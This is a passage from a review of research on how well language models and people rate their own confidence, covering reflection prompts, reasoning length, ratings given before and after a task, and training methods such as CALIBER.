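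Gemini and Llama hardly changed their behaviour, although their ratings became more informative. The researchers ranked the questions by each model's ratings and measured accuracy on the top-ranked questions at different cut-offs. Averaged over all cut-offs, Llama's accuracy was 0.39 when questions were ranked by confidence and 0.50 when ranked by the mean of all three ratings. Gemini's accuracy was 0.66 and 0.71 respectively. Averaging three competence ratings therefore helped, unlike averaging all seven dimensions. Yet Gemini skipped almost no questions outside the moral ones, which is another case of a model not acting on its ratings.

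### The version nobody has tested

In all these experiments, models wrote their ratings as bare numbers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proposed that a model discuss the dimensions freely and then give one final rating, but they did not test this, and no later work seems to have tested it either.

In their main experiment, each model always rated six other dimensions before rating its confidence. As a check, the researchers had four models rate confidence alone on the five-task subset. The two sets of ratings agreed closely, with intraclass correlations between 0.90 and 0.96, where 1 would mean identical ratings. This suggests that rating the other dimensions first hardly changed the confidence rating. Written deliberation might have more effect, since a model can bring up facts in writing that it cannot express in a number.

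The later method closest to the proposal adds a record of the model's past results, which plain reflection lacks. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have a model solve a task, reflect briefly on its solution and state its confidence. Their method, XConf, then searches the model's past attempts for the 50 closest matches, meaning similar tasks on which it stated similar confidence. The model is given a selection of these, with their outcomes and the lessons it drew from them, then names any recurring mistake and gives a new confidence rating. The final figure is the average of this rating and the model's success rate on the 50 matches. The record can show, for example, that a model usually states 0.9 on tasks it gets right six times in ten.

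Zhang and colleagues tested XConf on nine benchmarks with four models. In 23 of 24 comparisons, its AUROC matched or exceeded that of agreement among ten sampled answers. But half of XConf's final figure is a statistic and the other half depends on graded outcomes, so the result does not show what reflection achieves alone. The result fits the human evidence that people improved more reliably when they could compare their work with a standard than when they only practised monitoring it.

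### Step-by-step reflection prompts

Researchers have tested reflection on the question itself far more often. The best-known early version is metacognitive prompting, which Yuqing Wang and Yun Zhao introduced in 2024. *Think²* (2026) lists the method's five stages as comprehension, judgement, evaluation, decision and confidence. For example, a model asked when the Suez Canal opened would restate the question, give 1859 as a first answer, check whether that might be the year digging began, give 1869 as its final answer, and then rate its confidence.

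*Think²* criticises the prompt for treating every task alike, however easy. It proposes a structure based on the work of the psychologist Ann Brown, in which the model explicitly diagnoses its errors and tries to repair them. Others have added checks by computer programs. In their survey, Liu and colleagues cite six studies in which reflection prompts notably improved reasoning. They also point out that many papers use the term "metacognition" for any review and revision of an answer.

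A prompt that raises accuracy reduces overconfidence even if the model's ratings stay the same and still fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a drop in overconfidence does not by itself show better self-assessment. Liu and colleagues also cite work in which reflection made models' statements of uncertainty more faithful, meaning closer to the uncertainty the model shows in other ways. This would not help with a mistake the model makes consistently, because a faithful report would express confidence in the wrong answer.

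In *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs*, Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2026) used two older models, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B, to grade conversations between users and an assistant on qualities such as coherence. In the basic version, the model gave a probability for every possible grade, and the most probable grade became its answer. In the reflective version, it first assessed each grade, checked that assessment for errors, and wrote a final assessment.

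| Prompt | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probability for every grade | 0.591 | 0.169 | 0.138 |
| The same, with reflection | 0.697 | 0.301 | 0.256 |
| With reflection and an adjustment | 0.740 | 0.175 | 0.125 |

Reflection made the ratings better at separating right grades from wrong ones but much worse as probabilities. The coding agents that looked for bugs showed almost the opposite, with better calibration and little reliable change in discrimination. The adjustment repaired most of the damage without any graded examples. It lowers confidence when the model also gave high probabilities to distant grades:

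adjusted confidence = Σ [cᵢ / (1 + |i − e|)] / Σ cᵢ

Here e is the chosen grade and cᵢ is the probability the model gave to grade i. If a model gives 0.8 to grade 4, 0.4 to grade 3 and 0.4 to grade 1, its adjusted confidence in grade 4 is (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1)/1.6, or 0.69. The formula only makes sense for answers with a natural order.

It is less clear that the reflection steps themselves raised AUROC. Reflection may have changed which grades the model chose, and Bodhwani and colleagues do not report accuracy for this comparison. A prompt that staged a debate did just as well, with an AUROC of 0.700. When they asked for a single answer with a single rating, reflection reached 0.687 and ordinary step-by-step reasoning reached 0.667. That comparison controls better for the extra thinking, and the difference is small.

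### When longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models already do some of what reflection prompts are meant to elicit. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six such models with versions that do not reason at length, on six sets of questions. They prompted every model to work out an answer, think about how sure it was, and then choose one of ten confidence levels. The reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration and discrimination in 33 of 36 comparisons. The true count may differ slightly, because the published results for two of the reasoning models are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

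The factual questions give the fairest comparison because reasoning changes accuracy less on them. On one set, a reasoning version of the GLM model got fewer questions right than the ordinary version (57% against 64%) but had a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643) and a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246). Yoon and colleagues also stopped the models at various points in their reasoning and asked for a rating. The ratings generally improved as the reasoning went on in the reasoning models, but showed no consistent improvement in the others.

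To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, the researchers edited what one model had written and had it rate its answer again. The table shows ECE followed by AUROC on two sets of factual questions.

| Reasoning that the model could see | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042, 0.782 | 0.195, 0.749 |
| Without the discussion of confidence | 0.063, 0.763 | 0.187, 0.718 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109, 0.837 | 0.262, 0.784 |
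| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161, 0.734 | 0.341, 0.728 |
| None | 0.150, 0.689 | 0.359, 0.618 |

The second row is the most relevant to the proposal by Bhattacharyya and colleagues. Having the model explicitly discuss how sure it was raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 and had no consistent effect on ECE. Thinking about the question helped more than thinking about confidence. Exploring alternatives had a large effect on calibration, which fits the earlier evidence that weighing rival answers helps. Its effect on discrimination is less certain. The text in the fourth row also lacked the discussion of confidence, so the right comparison is with the second row. AUROC in the fourth row was lower than in the second on one set of questions and slightly higher on the other.

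A prompt can also give ordinary models some of the benefit. Yoon and colleagues showed ordinary models three examples of a reasoning model's output. On TriviaQA, GLM's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose by less than two points. This is among the best evidence that a prompt can improve self-assessment, but the models tested were open models with about 32 billion parameters, and most newer models reason at length without examples. Adding "Wait" to the end of a reasoning model's reasoning to make it continue did not reliably improve its ratings further.

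### When it may harm

The evidence against longer reasoning is weaker than the papers' titles suggest. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from climate reports and asked it to rate how confident the reports' scientists had been in each, from low to very high. As the model's reasoning budget grew, its ratings became more overconfident and, beyond a modest budget, its accuracy stopped improving or fell. However, it was rating other people's confidence, not the chance that its own answer was right. With web search, the same model matched the scientists' label for 88% of statements, compared with 45% at its best reasoning budget. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than long reasoning, but the labels are printed in the public reports, so the model may have found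 them through search.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that a model can grow more confident in its first idea as it reasons, because each new sentence builds on what it has already written. Its confidence would then keep rising after its accuracy had stopped improving. Their test does not support this. On 47 trick questions, Llama 3.1 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 percentage points at every level. These results cannot both be true of the same data, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

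The mechanism is still plausible. In the flaw-finding study described earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident after rereading its own reasoning. Length may matter less than whether the extra text considers other answers or only elaborates on the first.

### Whether confidence follows the wording

Reflection prompts change a model's wording as well as its thinking, and the wording might affect confidence directly. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases in the reasoning of seven models that were associated with high or low confidence. Most of the study measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option after the words "So, the answer is". The phrases were broadly similar when the models stated their confidence instead.

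Surprisingly, phrases that a reader would take as signs of doubt, such as "options hmm" and "answer wait let", were associated with higher confidence. Words common in mathematics problems, such as "denote", "equation" and "subtract", were associated with lower confidence, so part of the pattern may reflect the type of question.

The researchers tested whether the phrases affect confidence by telling the models either to avoid or to use the five phrases most strongly associated with high confidence. If the phrases cause overconfidence, avoiding them should improve calibration and using them should worsen it. The table shows ECE.

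| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to avoid the phrases | Told to use the phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 |
| Phi-4 (reasoning) | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 |

In five of the seven models, ECE fell both when the instruction was to use the phrases and when it was to avoid them, so the phrases themselves cannot be the whole explanation. The instructions also changed the answers. Accuracy rose from 27% to 50% when Qwen2.5 avoided the phrases, and fell from 66% to 25% when Phi-4 mini used them. Ozaki and colleagues compared the main prompts with versions that did not mention overconfidence, so the main prompts apparently did mention it and may have worked partly as a hint to be less sure. The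 experiment shows that instructions about wording can shift confidence considerably, but not that particular words cause the shift.

The edited reasoning in the study by Yoon and colleagues is cleaner evidence, because its content stayed almost the same. When the discussion of confidence had already been removed, also removing "maybe" and similar hedges raised ECE on TriviaQA from 0.063 to 0.109, but raised AUROC from 0.763 to 0.837. The model mostly gave one of two ratings, 95% for answers that were generally right and 65% for answers that were generally wrong. The hedges had made its ratings more realistic on average but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

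The choice of reflective word seems to have little effect on accuracy. *Believe Your Model* (2026) describes a method that inserts such a word when a model's confidence drops partway through its reasoning. Average accuracy across five benchmarks was between 66.8% and 67.1% whether the word was "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively".

The wording of the request for a rating also matters. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the effects of rewording the prompt that asks for an answer and the prompt that asks for confidence. Stated confidence was less stable when the confidence prompt changed (a robustness score of 0.913) than when the answer prompt changed (0.986). A prompt that asks a model to reflect and then rate itself usually changes the wording of the rating request too, so a fair test would keep the final question identical and vary only the reflection before it.

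## Ratings before a task, after it, and both together

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also proposed asking a model for one rating before a task and another after it. Students do much the same when they predict an exam score and estimate it again afterwards. The later estimate is usually more accurate, so the first rating is worth collecting only if it adds information the second lacks.

### What people learn from attempting a task

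In *The Role of Answer Justification in Multiple-Choice Testing*, students who took an ordinary test overestimated their scores beforehand. Their estimates afterwards were more accurate, though sometimes too low. Psychologists call this improvement the postdiction superiority effect, and think it arises because students remember details of taking the test, such as which questions they had to guess.

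In *But I Was So Sure!*, Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016) collected a rating for every question instead of one estimate for a whole test, so they could also measure discrimination. They gave 97 volunteers 20 seconds to work on each of 30 anagrams, then briefly showed a word and asked whether it was the solution. One group rated their confidence after responding, another after seeing the word but before responding, and a third before seeing the word.

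| When people rated their confidence | Rise in the odds of being right, per point on a four-point scale |
|---|---|
| After responding | 88% |
| After seeing the word, before responding | 49% |
| Before seeing the word | 34% |

All three kinds of rating predicted accuracy, but ratings made after responding predicted it best. People who said after responding that they were guessing were right about 53% of the time, close to chance. People who said before seeing the word that they expected to guess were right about 65% of the time.

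The middle row is surprising because those people had all the information they needed and could have decided silently. Siedlecka and colleagues suggest that responding itself provides information, for example when someone notices a slip while pressing the key. The evidence for this is weak, since the difference between the first two rows only just reached significance on a one-sided test.

In *Metacognition about the past and future*, Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016) asked the same 39 people for both kinds of rating. In each of 200 trials, participants decided which of two circles contained more dots, then rated their confidence. Before every fifth trial, they also predicted whether they would get it right. The later ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but the predictions did so no better than chance. Participants were overconfident both times, by amounts that did not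 differ reliably.

The poor discrimination of the predictions is weak evidence about people's ability, however, because they had not yet seen the dots and the researchers had made every trial equally hard, with a success rate of about 67%. The best possible prediction was therefore the same number every time, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. People's predictions instead rose and fell with their confidence on the last few trials.

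Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, found a similar pattern in 26 people who looked for a target among six striped patches. When a person's confidence after a trial was one standard deviation higher, the odds that they had been right were 82% higher. For confidence before a trial, the figure was 7%, which was not reliably different from zero. But people who were more confident on average before the trials got more of them right, so their predictions contained some information about their general ability, though little or none about the next trial.

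A prediction can separate right answers from wrong ones only if the questions differ in difficulty and the person can tell which are hard. Attempting a question adds evidence about that attempt, such as how quickly an answer came to mind.

### Whether the first rating changes what follows

Asking for a rating can change the performance it is meant to predict. Psychologists call this reactivity. The best evidence concerns judgements of learning that people make immediately after studying an item. *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 175 experiments with 15,079 adults, found that making these judgements improved memory by 0.22 standard deviations on average.

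The effect depended on the material. Judging helped people remember related word pairs (0.44) and slightly harmed their memory for unrelated ones (−0.09). Existing theories explain only some of these differences. Experiments showing a benefit also seemed more likely to be published, so the true average effect may be smaller.

These people were learning material for a later test, and a rating made before a quiz question might not have the same effect. The meta-analysis also concerns memory, so it does not show whether a first rating anchors the second. Because of that risk, Fleming and colleagues excluded every retrospective rating that followed a prediction on the same trial.

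In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people's self-confidence was highly consistent before and after a planning task. Either anchoring or a stable view of their own ability could explain this. In the dots experiment, people who were overconfident in their predictions also tended to be overconfident afterwards (correlation 0.43), although the two sets of ratings came from different trials.

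A language model's first rating can affect its answer or second rating only if the first rating stays in the context. Researchers can prevent this effect by making each request in a separate conversation, but then the model cannot use the first rating either. To measure reactivity, they would compare the model's answers and final ratings with and without the first rating in the context.

### Ratings by models before and after answering

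Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same drawing game, in which they identified 20 rough sketches. Each participant predicted a score after five practice sketches and estimated it again at the end. The researchers tested 164 people and ran each chatbot 30 times. The last two columns show how far the estimates were from the true scores, on average.

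| | True score | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 13.5 |

People's estimates improved a little after the task, while both chatbots became more overconfident. Gemini recognised about one of the 20 sketches but estimated afterwards that it had recognised 14. The ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found could have contributed, since each chatbot was then assessing its own answers. However, these models date from 2024, and in a later study with factual questions, Claude models became better calibrated after answering.

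In *Beyond Calibration*, published in October 2026, Kale tested two newer models on 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic riddles. Neither model could see its first rating when it gave its second, so the first could not anchor the second.

| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
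| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

AUROC was higher after answering in five of the six rows, but only the increase for Claude in mathematics is clearly larger than the margin of error. Claude's ratings before starting did not separate the mathematics problems it would solve from those it would not, while its ratings afterwards placed a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time. Both models' ratings were also better after answering than before on 201 questions about local news from Marathi-speaking India, a subject on which they had little knowledge. For GPT, ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.287 and AUROC rose from 0.521 to 0.579.

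Claude's ratings on the riddles got worse on both measures, and the rise in ECE is too large to be chance. Kale attributes this to the false certainty that writing out a long chain of reasoning can create. The experiment also limited every reply to 450 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer solutions. A model may rate the first half of a sensible argument highly even though the argument never reached an answer.

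An earlier paper by Kale, *Future Confidence Distillation* (July 2026), covers the same two models and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. These are the open models' averages, calculated from each model's results.

| Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Logic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

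The gains are small but consistent. AUROC rose in all 15 combinations of model and subject, by between 0.02 and 0.08, and ECE fell in 14 and stayed the same in one. Average AUROC also rose for probes trained on the models' hidden states, from 0.70 to 0.76 on factual questions and from 0.63 to 0.72 on logic. The attempt therefore seems to leave useful information inside the model, and the stated rating reflects only part of it.

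The July and October papers describe different question sets and word the first request differently, yet 22 of the 24 figures for GPT and Claude match to within rounding, so the July figures do not independently confirm the October ones. Both exceptions concern logic, and one reverses a conclusion. In the July paper, Claude's ECE on logic fell from 0.34 before it answered to 0.27 afterwards, but in the October paper it rose to 0.47.

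The October figure fits better with the rest of its table, which gives a Brier score of 0.456 for the same ratings. The third term of the Brier score cannot exceed 0.25, so calibration error must account for at least 0.206, which corresponds to a typical gap of 45 points between confidence and accuracy. An ECE of 0.27 would be hard to reconcile with a gap that large. Still, the result changes direction between two papers by the same author, so it needs to be tested again.

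A rating before answering costs less than one after, regardless of how accurate it is. Kale estimates that the later rating costs 2.3 to 2.5 times as much, because the model has to produce an answer first. If the user wants the answer anyway, a later rating adds only one short request. But if the aim is to decide which questions to send to a stronger model or a person, only an early rating can avoid producing an answer that nobody will use.

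### Why the two ratings should differ

A rating before a task and a rating after it estimate different probabilities. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write them as:

rating before = P(right | question)

rating after = P(right | question, reasoning, answer)

A rating given before a task estimates the model's average success rate over all the answers it might give to the question, while a rating given afterwards is about the one answer it gave. If a model solves a certain question 40% of the time, its rating should be 40% before every attempt. Afterwards, it should give a high rating to the attempts that look sound and a low rating to the rest.

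Now suppose the model checks each answer, for example by substituting it back into an equation, and the check passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 40 of 100 answers are right, 36 of those pass, as do 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 54 answers that pass, 36 are right, so the model's confidence after a pass should be 67%. Of the 46 that fail, 4 are right, so its confidence after a failure should be 9%.

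This is Bayes' rule again, with p as the rating before the attempt:

confidence after a pass = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.3(1 − p))

A model that bases its confidence on the check alone, without using its first rating, would in effect start every question at 50% confidence. The same check result would then give the same confidence for every question.

| Success rate on the question | Correct confidence after a pass | Correct confidence after a failure | Confidence from the check alone |
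|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 2% | 75% or 12.5% |
| 40% | 67% | 9% | 75% or 12.5% |
| 80% | 92% | 36% | 75% or 12.5% |

The error is largest for hard questions. If the model rarely solves such questions, an answer that passes the check should be rated 25%, but a rating based on the check alone would be 75%. Using the check alone also ranks answers wrongly, since an answer that fails the check on an easy question (36%) is more likely to be right than one that passes on a hard question (25%).

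Suppose the model answers 500 questions that it solves 10% of the time and 500 that it solves 80% of the time. A first rating equal to these success rates has an AUROC of 0.85. The check alone has an AUROC of 0.80, and a rating that uses both has an AUROC of 0.93. So a rating made after the work can discriminate worse than one made before it if the later rating uses an informative check but neglects the difficulty of the question.

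This may have happened to the coding agents, whose estimates before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than an ordinary review of the finished patch did. Kaddour and colleagues' explanation is that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task, which would mean that the reviewer neglects the first rating. The kind of work may also matter, because a mathematical solution contains most of what a reader needs to check it, whereas a patch can fail because of code elsewhere, and the reviewers could not run anything.

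Ownership bias is a less likely reason, since raising every rating by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged. The difference could also be chance, because each agent had only 100 tasks. Kale's results come from 400 to 750 questions per set, and most of those results show the opposite, so the coding result is weak evidence that early ratings are better in any way.

### Training a model to give both ratings

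Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, trains a model to state one confidence rating before it reasons and another after it answers. The training changes the model's parameters, so the results do not show that asking for two ratings in a prompt would work.

CALIBER uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model attempts each mathematics problem 32 times. If 13 attempts are right, the target for the first rating is 13/32, or 0.41, on all 32 attempts. The target for the second rating is 1 on the 13 right attempts and 0 on the other 19. The score for each attempt is:

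score = correct + valid format + [1 − (first rating − share right)²] + [1 − (second rating − correct)²]

Here "correct" and "valid format" are each 1 or 0. The squared errors work like the Brier score, so the model scores best on average by stating its true chance of being right. Without the points for a correct answer, a model could score well by giving wrong answers with very low confidence.

The first rating was hard to train. The method learns from differences in score among attempts at the same problem, but all 32 attempts have the same target for the first rating, so their scores for it hardly differ. When Finlay and colleagues trained everything together from the start, the first rating collapsed to a few values. So they began by training it without the second rating or the points for correctness, for 400 of the 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model and for 100 steps in a 30-billion-parameter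 (30B) model.

The most useful comparison is with a version trained on the same target that gave a rating only after answering. The table shows the accuracy of the final rating on mathematics, which the models had trained on, and on three sets of questions unlike the training data.

| Model and questions | ECE, one rating | ECE, both | AUROC, one rating | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.753 | 0.806 |
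| 7B, GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.601 | 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.655 | 0.669 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.807 | 0.797 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.618 | 0.731 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.808 | 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.670 | 0.673 |

Adding the first rating lowered ECE in all eight rows. AUROC rose in five and fell in three, mostly by small amounts, so the evidence for better discrimination is mixed. On TriviaQA, a method that gave only a final rating and was trained on the share of correct attempts discriminated better than CALIBER at both sizes (0.840 and 0.868). For every method, the researchers used the mathematics test questions to choose which stage of training to report, so the mathematics results look better than they would on new problems.

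When trained to give only a rating before reasoning, the 30B model reached an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics, but its AUROC was 0.508 because it gave nearly every problem the same rating.

In another comparison, Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets, so that the first rating had to predict whether the individual answer would be right and the second had to predict the share of right attempts. The swapped version had a higher ECE on all three unfamiliar sets of questions, for example 0.256 against 0.111 for the 30B model on TriviaQA. On mathematics, swapping made the 30B model worse but the 7B model very slightly better. The result supports matching each target to the information available at the time. But the paper reports 400 steps of initial training for the swapped version, compared with 100 for the 30B version of CALIBER, so the schedule could explain part of the difference at that size.

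CALIBER's second ratings did depend on how the attempt went. One problem asked how many people each infected person infects if a single case becomes 196 after two rounds. The 7B model began with 80% confidence. It then wrote an equation with no whole-number solution, although the problem asked for one, so it guessed 14 (the right answer is 13) and lowered its confidence to 30%. The next table shows the average ratings for right and wrong answers on two sets of questions.

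| Model and questions | Right answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 79% → 84% | 63% → 55% |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 64% → 81% | 51% → 54% |
| 30B, mathematics | 94% → 87% | 91% → 65% |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 90% → 80% | 89% → 53% |

The 7B model's first rating distinguished easier questions from harder ones. The 30B model's first rating barely did, and it was far too high on unfamiliar material. It averaged 88% on SimpleQA, where the model got about 5% of the questions right. Finlay and colleagues suggest that CALIBER works because the model first forms a realistic estimate of whether it can solve the question. That could be true of the 7B model, but the 30B model's first rating contained almost no information, so the benefit for that model must have come from something else in the training.

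### Ways of combining two ratings

Someone who has two ratings but cannot retrain the model needs a rule for combining them. The example of 500 hard and 500 easy questions shows the effect of different rules. The first rating is 10% for a hard question and 80% for an easy one. The second is 75% or 12.5%, depending only on the result of the check.

| Rule | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| First rating only | 0.854 | 0.000 |
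| Second rating only | 0.800 | 0.031 |
| Lower of the two | 0.902 | 0.094 |
| Higher of the two | 0.881 | 0.125 |
| Average | 0.929 | 0.131 |
| Correct update | 0.929 | 0.000 |

Every rule that combines the two ratings discriminates better than either rating alone, but taking the lower, the higher or the average of the two gives poorly calibrated results. The average ranks the questions correctly but gives 42.5% to hard questions that pass, when the correct figure is 25%. Recalibration could fix this. These results assume a second rating that is made without using the first, and a perfectly calibrated first rating, which real models do not give.

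Taking the lower rating is a reasonable precaution with an overconfident model, since it can only reduce confidence. Among the coding agents, the lower rating was better calibrated than ordinary review, but the higher rating discriminated better in two of the three models. The table shows the opposite order, so neither rule is reliably better at finding errors. A fixed average of the two ratings could also be unreliable, since Meyer and colleagues found that averaging stated confidence with agreement among answers did not work reliably across models.

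A fitted model can learn how much weight each rating deserves. A simple version works with log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds(combined) = a × log-odds(first) + b × log-odds(second) + c

The values of a, b and c come from graded answers. In the example, a and b should both be 1 and c should be 0, which reproduces the correct update exactly. For the question the model solves 40% of the time, the first rating has odds of 2 to 3 and a pass has odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

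The same weights would be wrong for a model whose second rating already accounts for the question's difficulty. If that rating is 67% after a pass, combining it again with the first rating gives 57%, because this counts the difficulty twice. Here a should be 0 and the second rating is enough. Whether the first rating is useful depends on how well the second already reflects the information the model had before the task, and determining that requires graded answers. Neither Kale nor Finlay and colleagues report how well the two ratings together would predict errors.

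The change between the ratings might also serve as a warning, with a person reviewing any answer whose rating falls sharply. Finlay and colleagues propose the change as a diagnostic, and in both of their models ratings fell further, or rose less, on wrong answers than on right ones. But a fall alone does not show that an answer is wrong, because the 30B model's ratings fell on average even for right answers on all four sets of questions.

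The change in rating also leaves out the level of confidence. An easy question whose rating falls from 80% to 36% is still more likely to be answered correctly than a hard one whose rating rises from 10% to 25%. In the example, even when both ratings are perfectly calibrated, ranking answers by the change gives an AUROC of only 0.68, compared with 0.93 for the second rating alone.

Kale tested whether the change in confidence could identify the kind of mistake. Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers into gaps in knowledge, invented facts and faulty reasoning, and the change did not differ reliably among the three. The level of confidence was more informative, since answers with invented facts had the highest average ratings both before the attempt (84%) and after it (76%). A reviewer who looked only for large drops in confidence would therefore miss many of these answers.

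## Whether what works for people should work for language models

Anyone who expects a human strategy to improve a language model's self-ratings is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The strategy works in people because it makes them use information that a quick judgement ignores.
2. Language models hold such information about their own chance of success.
3. A prompt can bring that information into the rating.
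4. The gain is larger than cheaper methods would give.

Experiments on people can support only the first premise. The others need evidence from models.

### What the strategies give people

Delay fits the first premise best, because it lets people find out whether they can still recall the answer. Opposing evidence fits less well, because people's confidence hardly depended on the opposing reasons they wrote down, and several experiments found no benefit. Structured reflection sometimes led to better diagnoses, but there is little evidence that it helped people recognise which diagnoses were wrong. Delay therefore has the best evidence in people but is the hardest to apply to language models, because a model does not change during a delay.

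Even a good self-assessment strategy can draw only on what a person believes, which may be false. In a 2021 perception experiment by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian, cited in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026), people's confidence followed how reliably they would give the same answer again more closely than it followed whether they were right. Someone who firmly but wrongly believes that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 will still recall that date easily after a delay, so the delay will not expose the error.

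### Whether a model knows its own abilities

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether a model's confidence reflects its own abilities or only how hard a question is for models in general. They asked 20 models from seven developers whether they could answer each question, yes or no, and separately had them answer it. The six benchmarks covered general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming, with 421 to 1,000 questions each.

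They then compared the models in pairs. If Claude replies yes to a question and Gemini replies no, Claude should do better on it, provided each reply reflects the model's own ability. The measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the more confident model does no better. It averaged 0.037 for general knowledge, 0.025 for olympiad mathematics and 0.072 for MATH, a set of competition problems.

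These values are small, and differences in overall ability explain most of them. A strong model that always answers yes and a weak one that always answers no will score well as a pair, even though neither judges individual questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

On factual questions, the models mostly agreed about which ones looked hard but differed in how readily they replied yes. For general knowledge, this shared ranking correlated at 0.59 with how hard the questions were for the models. The correlation fell to 0.23 without the questions that nearly all models got right or wrong, or judged alike. The average reply of all the models predicted a model's results about as well as, or better than, 20 repeated judgements by that model. For GPT-4o on MATH, the group average had an AUROC of 0.742,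 compared with 0.630 for GPT-4o's own judgements.

However, a single yes or no is a coarse measure. A model that is 60% sure and one that is 90% sure will probably both reply yes, so the comparison would miss the difference between them.

Two studies with finer measures mostly agree with Moran and Whiting. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's results. When the models saw only the question, it made almost no difference which one made the prediction (77.6% right for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen). When they also saw the answer, Qwen predicted both models' results better, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

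Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found a small exception. They trained probes to predict whether a model answered correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. Overall, the model's own states had little or no advantage. But models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's states could also help predict another's results. On factual questions where two models had different results, a model's own states predicted its result about 5% better, in all three models tested. They had no advantage in mathematics.

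The second premise is therefore partly true. Models hold information about their chance of success, but most of it is about the question, and another model would have it too.

### Confidence that guides behaviour

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's confidence affects what it does. They used 1,000 factual questions with four options each and ran the study in four phases.

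1. The model had to answer. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option and, in a separate request, its stated confidence.
2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers altered the hidden states of one model, Gemma 3 27B, on 500 questions. They took the average difference between its states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted that difference while Gemma worked.
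4. They told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%.

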